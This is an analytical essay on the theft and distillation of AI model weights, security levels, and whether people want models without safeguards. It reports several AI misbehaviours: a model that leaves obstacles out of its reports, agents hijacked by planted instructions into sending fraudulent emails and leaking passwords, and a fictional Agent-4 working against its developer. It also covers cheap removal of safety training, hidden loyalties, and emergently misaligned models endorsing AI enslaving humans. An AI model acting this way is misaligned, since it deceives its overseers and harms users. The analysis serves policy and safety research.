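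The expected payoff changes if the rival's own government protects it. If being identified cost the company in the table only $300 million, it would gain $60 million on average. It might still struggle to earn money from the weights. According to *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and most Chinese developers give away their best models. Releasing stolen weights would give the victim evidence of the theft, so the company would probably do better to use them privately for its own research.

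A state can also benefit from uses that no customer pays for, such as espionage and military planning. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened encryption. American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Protothema, a Greek news site, describes a worry that foreign spy agencies are storing intercepted messages to decipher once they have the means. A model that helped them do so would be valuable to them even if they never sold its output.

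States are also better at stealing. RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 per cent chance of carrying out one kind of attack on an AI developer, while the most capable states would have more than an 80 per cent chance. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter aircraft. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, but China obtained many of the designs and built a similar aircraft. A state may spend millions of dollars finding an unknown weakness in widely used software, and each time it uses the weakness, it risks someone discovering and fixing it. States therefore have to choose their targets, and the leading AI developers are an obvious choice.

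The harm that retaliation would do to a state is hard to estimate. The United States could withhold chips from China, whose AI industry depends on them, but it already sells few. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that Chinese buyers can get Nvidia's H200 chips only under conditions that include a 25 per cent surcharge, and cannot get the newer Blackwell chips at all. An American official called the first shipments "trivial". Losing shipments that small would not punish China much, though losing the prospect of larger sales might.

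Security can discourage theft without making it impossible. If better protection reduced the state's chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent and changed nothing else, the state would lose $200 million on average by trying.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 study examined how much protection would be enough to stop each kind of thief. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including senior staff at AI companies and government security specialists. They listed 38 ways someone might obtain a model's weights and estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each. They then defined five security levels, each a set of measures intended to stop one class of attacker. The descriptions below follow Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic.

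| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Individuals making random attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunists who attack many targets at once, such as ransomware gangs |
| SL3 | Well-resourced groups that are not working for a state, such as Lapsus$ |
| SL4 | Less capable states, and leading states that do not make this developer a priority |
| SL5 | Leading states that badly want these particular weights |

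A developer can reach the first level with ordinary commercial products. The highest level requires advanced isolation of the computers that hold the weights, and some measures that did not yet exist when RAND wrote its report. RAND also listed steps that any leading developer could take within a year, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. In May 2024, none of these steps was in wide use.

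The levels mark points on a continuous scale of attackers, so a developer just below SL3 may be nearly as safe from criminals as one just above it. A level also doesn't guarantee that a developer would withstand any particular attack. A developer could meet SL4 against a state with other priorities but fall short if that state made stealing the weights its top priority.

### How well developers are protected

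In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

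Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reported. Anthropic said that resisting advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required industry and government to work together. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the level required.

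If Ladish's guess and the newer assessments are both roughly right, these two companies have improved by at most about one security level in nearly three years. Anthropic's valuation rose about 500-fold between September 2023 and November 2026, so the potential gain from stealing model weights has probably grown much faster than the protection. This comparison somewhat understates the companies' progress, because attackers have better tools than in 2024 and a developer has to improve just to stay at the same level.

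Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters, in French translation) that there are few known cases of anyone stealing model weights, although OpenAI and Anthropic have described many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' answers. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click if it stole an advanced model's weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

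The public cases that RAND found were leaks. It counted at least one model, and arguably two, that were among the most capable of their time and that leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports about a Meta model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. These leaks were discovered because the weights became public, but a spy would keep stolen weights secret.

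The lack of known thefts by states is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. If states had stolen weights three times, and each theft had a one in five chance of becoming public, there would still be a 51 per cent chance that none had become public. Ladish points out that leaked American intelligence records list many targets whose compromise never became public. In 2024 he expected that a state had already stolen weights or other important secrets from an AI company, though he did not name a case.

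The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at outside firms gained access to Anthropic models that were not part of their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of these models, Mythos Preview, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed it within 90 minutes. The contractors could put questions to the model but did not get its weights. Anthropic evidently guarded the weights better than it guarded access to the model, but anyone who mainly wanted answers would not have needed the weights.

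### Whether misalignment would put a thief off

A thief who doesn't know that a model is misaligned has no reason to avoid it, and he may know less about its faults than an ordinary customer does. Developers publish safety results for the models they release, so a thief can read that GPT-6.2 Astra tends to leave obstacles out of its reports. For an unreleased model, he would have to steal the developer's test results along with the weights, and the tests may not have found every fault.

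A thief who suspects that a model is misaligned may give that risk little weight. If a misaligned copy would cost the state in the table $10 billion on average, the state would still attempt the theft unless it put the chance of misalignment above 36 per cent. It would also count only its own losses, although a system that escaped its control might do most of its damage elsewhere. Stealing the weights does not commit the state to using them for anything important. It can first study the model on isolated computers and then decide how far to trust it, so the risk of misalignment may deter it from some uses but not from the theft.

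Ladish expects thieves to be less careful than developers, because theft selects for people who are under pressure and willing to take risks. Many plans for using a system that may be misaligned depend on a cautious operator who limits its permissions, watches what it does and stops when something looks wrong. A thief who broke into a company to catch up with it is unlikely to give up much of the time he gained for these precautions. He also wouldn't get the containment that OpenAI relied on when it resumed training, so he would have to build his own.

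Refusals learned in training are even less of an obstacle. Ladish's organisation, Palisade Research, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A thief who does the same gets a system that at least appears obedient. But he has no comparably cheap way to find and remove a hidden aim, and careless retraining could add new faults.

A state that steals a model might worry more about a hidden loyalty than about random errors. A model has a hidden loyalty if somebody deliberately trained it to serve a particular person, company or government without telling its users. Suppose the state fears that an American model would secretly sabotage the work of an army hostile to the United States. Random errors would do the army some harm in any year, but deliberate sabotage could come during a war, when it would help the enemy most, so years of good work in peacetime would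 do little to rule it out.

That fear would probably affect some uses much more than others. In the table, the stolen model is worth $5 billion to the state. Suppose that $2 billion of this comes from work that its own engineers can check, such as ordinary programming, and $3 billion from military uses in which they would have to trust the model. If the loyalty led the state to give up all the military uses, its profit from the theft would fall by five sixths but would still be $300 million on average.

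A developer might get some of this deterrence without building a hidden loyalty into the model, since a thief can't be sure that it has none. Honest customers can't be sure either, so a foreign bank or an allied government that heard rumours of a hidden loyalty would have good reason to buy elsewhere. If the loyalty were real, the model would be misaligned from the point of view of every operator it did not favour, and an employee who knew how the loyalty worked might redirect it towards himself.

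### A copy taken before the alignment work is finished

A model can do valuable work before its developer has finished aligning it. A thief who copies it at that point gets its abilities without the later corrections. If he skips the remaining alignment work, he may be running the model before the developer releases it.

Suppose a developer finishes the main training at month 0 and spends four months on alignment and testing before release. A thief needs one month to get a stolen copy running. If he finishes the alignment work himself, he starts once the copy is running and works as fast as the developer would have.

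| Month of theft | Alignment work done by then | Thief deploys at once | Thief finishes the alignment work first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Month 1, three months before the developer | Month 5, one month after |
| 2 | Half | Month 3, one month before | Month 5, one month after |
| 4 | All | Month 5, one month after | Month 5, one month after |

The last column is the same in every row because a careful thief always deploys a month after the developer, however early he steals the model. The careless thief's head start therefore comes entirely from skipping alignment work, so early theft appeals most to people who don't intend to do that work. The possible head start grows if the developer spends longer on alignment. If that work took nine months, a thief who stole the model at month 0 could deploy it eight months before the developer's release.

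In practice, developers do some alignment during the main training, and much of the later work makes a model more useful, so a thief who skipped all the later work might have a rather poor product. He could do the part that improves the model's answers and skip the search for hidden faults. That would take longer than a month, but he would still save time on the tests that delay a careful developer most.

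The same problem lasts longer when a developer shelves a model or uses it only internally. Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily for its own work and had no plans to release it, so there was no obvious end to the period in which a thief could have the model and the public could not. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should secure internal models at least well enough to defeat the class of attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. It describes OpenAI's safety framework as an apparent exception in accepting that such models may need more protection than those on sale. Developers are tempted to protect internal models less, because their staff want to use the newest model freely and no customer has yet asked how well the company protects it.

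### What theft does to a leader's willingness to wait

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how a theft might lead the victim to deploy a misaligned system. OpenBrain, an American company, builds Agent-2, an AI that greatly speeds up its research. In February 2027, China steals the weights and gives them to its own leading developer. OpenBrain stays ahead and builds Agent-3 and then Agent-4. In the autumn, the company finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned and working against it. A committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or stop and build a safer system, with the Chinese developer only about two months behind.

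The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee continues with Agent-4 after some superficial repairs, and its successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, and people keep control. The theft makes waiting look riskier to the committee but doesn't determine its choice. The scenario illustrates an argument, since its writers chose the size of the lead and the consequences of each decision.

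China's best models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. If an American developer spends four months on alignment work and releases its model at month 4, a Chinese competitor should match it around month 10.5. Unless the competitor learns from the release, the developer could spend up to six more months on alignment and still be first. But if the competitor steals the model at month 0 and deploys it at month 1, the developer's month 4 release comes three months later. A developer that cares about being first then has a reason to cut its alignment work from four months to one, or to none.

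Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead over China, partly to allow more time to manage the risks. This works only if the leaders use the extra time to improve safety. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If so, a hurried American developer usually fears another American company most. A theft would make it hurry more only if the thief overtook its American competitors, or if the government began to treat the race as a national emergency.

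A shortage of chips also limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. Suppose China stole an American model and started running it three months before the Americans did, with each country using all of its computing power. The United States would overtake China in total work done within about a week of starting. If it used only a quarter of its chips, this would take a month. A thief with few chips also has trouble using a stolen model to train its successor. Hindustan Times quotes Amodei as saying that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

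This argument is a strong reply to the fear that a thief would overtake the whole American industry, but it is weaker for uses that need only a few copies of the model. Breaking into a power company or designing a weapon might take only a tiny part of a country's chips, and having the model three months early could matter a lot if the victims had not yet prepared.

The stolen model also becomes obsolete. With the current gap of six and a half months, a state that stole a released model and took a month to set it up would gain about five and a half months before its own developers caught up. It might gain less, because its companies can copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in by training on its answers, though the gap presumably already reflects some of that copying. A single theft therefore looks less important than continuing access, which would give the state each new model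 as the developer finished it. In the scenario, OpenBrain moves on from Agent-2 within weeks. If the thief had also obtained Agent-3 and Agent-4, OpenBrain would have had no lead left to use for safety work.

### The cost of security

Better security would protect a leading developer's advantage, but some measures would also slow its work. Rosen says that developers would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see. OpenAI had taken some of these steps by 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the company kept internal systems offline unless somebody approved a connection, and let employees work only on projects for which they had clearance. People working on its o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Such a rule limits how much one employee can leak, but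 it also makes it harder for employees to learn that another team has already solved a problem they are working on.

Anthropic has given a rare indication of how much delay a developer will accept. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes steps the company took voluntarily to act on Amodei's proposals for legislation. Mathur reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. It moved more than 100 additional employees to this and other safety work, set up restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

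By the earlier estimate, the company's newest models earn about $2 billion a month after computing costs, so six weeks without those earnings would cost roughly $2.8 billion. The delay probably cost much less, since customers can keep using the existing models. Some of that cost was also for alignment rather than security. It is still a substantial sacrifice for a company that had just gone public. Amodei argues that such choices help with recruitment and lead other companies to copy them, which would recover some of the money.

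Reaching SL5 would cost far more. Ladish guessed in 2024 that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that the figure was rough. He also cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research might take five years. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $17.5 billion, so a third would have been nearly $6 billion. But much of the cost of security doesn't grow in proportion to sales, so the share may be smaller now that the company is much larger.

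A developer has a commercial reason to protect its weights. Under the earlier assumptions about competition, a rival with a stolen copy would cost Anthropic between $6.6 billion and $9 billion of the $12 billion that its newest models might earn in six months. But a state that secretly used the weights for espionage would take no customers, so Anthropic might lose very little. The developer's loss is therefore likely to be smallest, relative to society's, in the thefts that SL4 and SL5 are meant to prevent.

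Developers that consider only their own losses can underinvest in security. Suppose that stronger protection costs $3 billion and reduces the chance of theft by a state from 30 to 10 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and society as a whole $50 billion, the protection is worth $400 million to the developer and $10 billion to society. The developer will not buy it, because it costs more than the developer would gain. This agrees with Ladish's judgement that commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

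One developer's security also achieves little if a thief can steal a similar model from another. If three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. If one developer spends enough to reduce its own risk to 1 per cent, the combined chance falls only to about 20 per cent, and the reduction is smaller if the thief turns to the other two. If all three reduce their risk to 1 per cent, the combined chance falls to 3 per cent. A developer that acts alone pays the full price of its security and falls behind its competitors, as it would if it alone slowed down for alignment.

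Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, therefore thinks that companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A common rule would delay them all by similar amounts, so no company would fall behind the others by obeying it. Ladish favours a partnership in which the government helps test the companies' defences, because its spies are better at breaking in than the specialists a company can hire. He doesn't want to leave the whole job to the government, which has itself been hacked, and he worries about giving it exclusive control of such a powerful technology.

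Some safety measures can conflict with security. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to employees', while RAND advises companies to give fewer people access to the weights. Both are possible if evaluators can question a model and read its records without being able to copy it, and RAND observes that most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted access to the weights. But an evaluator looking for a hidden aim or loyalty in a model may want to examine the weights themselves. A developer with something to hide could cite security to refuse, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was protecting the weights or trying to avoid a delayed release.

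## Copying by distillation and the demand for models without safeguards

A developer that keeps its weights perfectly secure can still lose part of their value, because a competitor can buy the model's answers and train its own model on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS, points out that this bypasses all the protections developers have paid for to secure their weights.

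### What a copy contains

CNAS describes several ways to learn from a stronger model besides copying its answers. A competitor that gets the stronger model to write out its reasoning can train on the steps as well as the answers. It can also use the stronger model to remove errors from existing training data, or to grade its own model's attempts at a problem. With grading, the weaker model learns from whichever of its attempts worked, so it isn't limited to imitation.

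In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explained that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. The competitor still needs a capable model of its own, along with chips and engineers. That model mostly learns the skills the competitor asks about, whereas someone who steals the weights also gets skills they hadn't thought of. When the developer releases a better model, the competitor has to repeat the process.

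### The campaigns that American companies reported

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| | Exchanges | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
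| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and from details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

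In the same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers, Taipei Times (2026) reported. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and disguised their requests by sending them through third parties.

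In a memorandum on 23 April, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy US AI models, but named no companies. According to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026), the White House promised to share information with developers, work with them on defences and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. It also conceded that the copies fall short of the originals, though they can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. In July, Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to Gokce's *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (2026).

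The government went further in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop models. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because that figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

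### How much the copiers gained

Several American companies have independently described the same behaviour, so the Chinese companies very likely collected answers on a large scale. It is much less clear how far this improved their models. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that Chinese developers keep up, and warned against assuming that their progress depends on theft.

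Some of the published claims are overstated. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even divided among three companies, this exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. A third of Lambert's estimate is 8 to 21 times that amount, or roughly one order of magnitude more. DeepSeek also accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If they were of average length, it collected 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than it is thought to have used for R1. On the same assumption, MiniMax collected more than 120 billion.

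The advisory's dates are also puzzling. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list is therefore weak evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1, which surprised American developers.

According to CNAS, measuring the gain properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the scale of a leading model, and outsiders have neither the data nor the model to start from. A rougher test is to see what happens when developers block the copying. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that OpenAI and Anthropic disrupted several campaigns and that Z.AI's next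 flagship, due in November 2026, fell behind schedule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the blocking to slow updates to existing models in particular, because copied answers matter most in the later stages of training. But the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas chips in the same month, and the effects of the two measures can't be separated from a single delayed model.

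### Why copying is cheaper than theft

At $10 per million tokens, Lambert's range of 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost a competitor $1.5 million to $4 million. In the earlier example, a rival company considered stealing weights worth $2 billion to it. The attempt would have gained $200 million on average before costs and retaliation, but including them turned this into an average loss of $1.35 billion.

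If distillation reliably gave the same company a tenth of what the weights are worth, it would also gain $200 million. If the answers and staff cost $10 million, and the company had an 80 per cent chance of being identified and losing $20 million in closed accounts and legal fees, distillation would earn it $174 million on average. The company would give up distillation only if being identified cost it more than about $240 million.

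Just Security says that those who copy models by distillation can expect to gain a lot and lose almost nothing. It recommends that the US government impose trade restrictions first, then full sanctions if the copying continues. The US Treasury secretary said in July 2026 that sanctions were "on the table". But by mid-October the government had not restricted any company's trade over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

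### The reply that everyone does it

China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the U.S. government punished Chinese developers for it. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Lin reports that the company had earlier attributed Kimi K3's improvement to a new architecture and denied that distillation was responsible.

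The ministry is right about distillation, which Google uses to make the cheaper Flash versions of its large Gemini models. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do something similar. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. The advisory lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download.

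American developers are also in an awkward position to sue, because they trained their own models on text from websites whose owners often objected. Elon Musk accused Anthropic of stealing training data on a massive scale. Just Security replies that scraping the web is not equivalent to running tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that people whose copyright an American company infringes can sue it in an American court. The distinction is fair, but it is a stronger objection to the fraudulent accounts than to the training. A Chinese company that bought answers openly would break its contract with the developer, but it is unsettled whether a model's answers count as trade secrets.

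### What the defences do to other customers

Developers can close suspicious accounts, but resellers replace them quickly, so the advisory also recommends that developers subtly alter answers to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that developers could limit the depth of the reasoning or switch the customer to a weaker model without saying so.

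Toner warns that tighter controls will probably also catch legitimate users. If a developer with 10 million honest accounts wrongly suspects one in a thousand, 10,000 customers will pay full price for answers that the developer has deliberately made worse. Those customers would find this hard to tell apart from hidden misalignment.

Many developers also hide their models' reasoning so that competitors can't train on it. This protects their revenue, but customers and independent researchers then can't check the reasoning for misbehaviour. A developer could instead show the reasoning only to trusted inspectors.

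### Whether copies inherit alignment

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but it does not report a test. The claim is plausible because of what copiers ask for, which in MiniMax's case was examples of coding. Millions of coding answers contain very few refusals to help with a biological weapon, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn to refuse. Training on Claude's answers also doesn't copy its filters. A copier that wants its model to refuse dangerous requests has to do much of that work itself, and so take on the alignment tax that it avoided by copying.

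The copy probably inherits much of the original model's willingness to follow instructions, because that willingness is part of what makes the answers good. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, direct alignment is easier to copy than social alignment. Copiers can also choose the norms they want. DeepSeek, for example, seems to have used Claude to write replies about dissidents and party leaders that would satisfy Chinese censors, which is a kind of alignment with the Chinese government's wishes.

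The most quoted evidence about a suspected copy comes from *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models. The centre gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware or handed over their users' passwords. In a separate test using a common trick for getting around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

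These results show that the model was much easier to misuse and hijack, but they don't show that distillation was the cause. DeepSeek may have spent less on defences than its American competitors. The centre also belongs to a government that accuses DeepSeek of theft, so independent tests would be useful. An experiment could isolate the effect of distillation by training two copies of one base model, the first on answers from another developer's model and the second on answers from elsewhere, and comparing how often each refused.

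The hijacking result also fits poorly into the argument about incentives, because customers are unlikely to pay extra for this weakness. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email and gives away its owner's password harms its owner, so a fraudster would want that fixed as much as a bank would.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A copy could also inherit the original model's faults, some of which would be visible in the training data. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes leaves obstacles out of its reports. A competitor that trained its own model on such reports would teach it to do the same.

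*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that distillation can copy a trait through training data that never mentions it. The researchers instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

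The researchers then repeated the experiment with a teacher model that earlier training had made broadly misaligned, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, including some answers that recommended violence. Students trained on numbers generated by ordinary models did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

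This seems to happen because the teacher and student start from identical weights. When the student learns to produce the teacher's numbers, its weights shift in a similar direction to the one the teacher's weights took in its later training, so the student also picks up the preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for a single small step of training.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were built on different base models. Moonshot did not build Kimi on Claude's weights, so this experiment gives little reason to think that Kimi would acquire a hidden aim of Claude's. The experiment is more relevant to developers that train one version of a model on the answers of another. DeepSeek did this when it fine-tuned V3 on the reasoning of R1, which it had built on the same base. Small companies that start from the same few open-weight models and swap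 training data are in a similar position. The experiments used artificial traits and short questions, so they don't establish how strong the effect would be in a commercial system, but they do show that a buyer could carefully read all the training data and find nothing wrong.

### Who wants a model without safeguards

Anyone who wants a model that refuses less can download one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 collections of model files whose publishers had altered open-weight models to weaken their safeguards. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models on requests for things such as election disinformation and help with crimes. They complied with 80 per cent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unaltered models. A few publishers accounted for most of the downloads.

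Download counts are a poor measure of demand. One enthusiast may download ten versions of the same model, and automated systems fetch files repeatedly. A company, however, may download a model once and run it for thousands of employees. The counts also don't show whether someone downloaded a model to commit fraud, write a violent novel or avoid being lectured.

The prices of criminal services give a better idea of what people will pay. In 2023, sellers on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot that wrote fraudulent emails and malicious code, for about €60 a month, and a rival called FraudGPT for $200 a month. By late 2025, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks, a successor called WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month or $220 for permanent access, and a similar tool was free. One would expect this fall in prices, since anyone can download an altered model for free.

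Services that sell criminals access to models without safeguards earn small sums. *Malla* (2024), a study of 212 such services by researchers at Indiana University, found that many were wrappers around altered open-weight models or around commercial models whose refusals the seller had learned to evade. One service earned roughly $28,000 in two months. At that rate, a criminal who spent $1 million trying to steal a leading model's weights would need about six years to earn it back, even if the theft succeeded and there were no other costs. The services' customers are low-skilled, and a group that uses a model for its own attacks may earn far more than these sellers do. Still, nothing in the services' earnings suggests a criminal market rich enough to pay for stolen frontier weights.

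Lawful users may prefer models without safeguards. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models refused to help Hugging Face's defenders, who turned to an open-weight model instead. Defenders have to examine malicious code and work out what it would do next. An attacker who wants to improve the same code may ask very similar questions, so a filter based only on the question will sometimes block defenders.

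In such an emergency, a weaker model that answers can be worth more than a stronger one that refuses. If an intrusion costs a company $100,000 an hour and refusals would delay its response by five hours, a model that doesn't refuse saves it $500,000. However, the defenders only needed a model that would help them, not one that would help anybody with anything. A developer could meet much of that demand by vetting customers in advance, as Anthropic did with the organisations it gave access to Mythos.

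That wouldn't satisfy every lawful customer. The US government, for instance, wanted to use Anthropic's models in ways that the company would not allow any customer to. The government spends far more on AI than the sellers of WormGPT have earned, so the most valuable demand for models with fewer safeguards may come from lawful buyers.

### Looking for demand for misaligned systems

There is no comparable evidence that people seek out misaligned systems. WormGPT's sellers advertised obedience. No seller is known to have charged more for a model because it pursued its own aims, and it is hard to think of a customer who would want such a model.

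Even people with destructive aims want a system that obeys them. In April 2023, somebody gave an experimental agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It ran some web searches, posted a few messages and accomplished nothing. Had it succeeded, the catastrophe would have been a case of misuse, because the system would have been doing what its operator asked. Most people who deliberately create misaligned models are researchers who need them for their studies.

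The nearest thing to consumer demand for misaligned models may be affection for a flattering chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and within days the company brought the old model back for paying customers. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most sycophantic version, and users had many reasons to prefer GPT-4o, including its warmth and familiarity. Some probably also liked being agreed with. If so, they wanted a pleasing trait that researchers count as misalignment, not a model that would work against them.

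Customers' continued spending on ChatGPT and Claude after the incidents of 2026 suggests that they tolerate misalignment. Tolerance is harder to measure than demand because it shows up only in the discount a buyer would require to accept a misaligned model. A developer could measure that discount by selling two versions of one model that differ only in a known fault, but no developer has an obvious reason to try.

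### When harmful training spreads

The two kinds of demand might still be linked if removing a model's safeguards also made it misaligned. A fraudster who wanted only a model without safeguards would then get a misaligned one. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of this.

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with an undisclosed security weakness. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, the retrained model said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On a broader set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 6 per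 cent of the time.

The researchers trained other versions to find out what was responsible.

| What the model learned from | Requests for harmful help | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | Mostly refused | None |
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Mostly refused | About 20% |
| The same code, requested for a security class | Mostly refused | Almost none |
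| Examples of compliance with harmful requests | Often granted | Rare |

The third row suggests that insecure code does little harm by itself. The model seems to have learned something broader from examples in which it secretly acted against the user. The fourth row matters most for the fraudster, because that model lost many of its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned. The model in the second row was misaligned but still refused most harmful requests. Evidently, a model can lose its safeguards and acquire bad aims independently.

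Someone who goes beyond removing refusals runs a greater risk. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), models trained on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. A criminal who trained a model on thousands of successful investment frauds would be using fairly similar material. He would be teaching the model to deceive the people it talks to, including himself.

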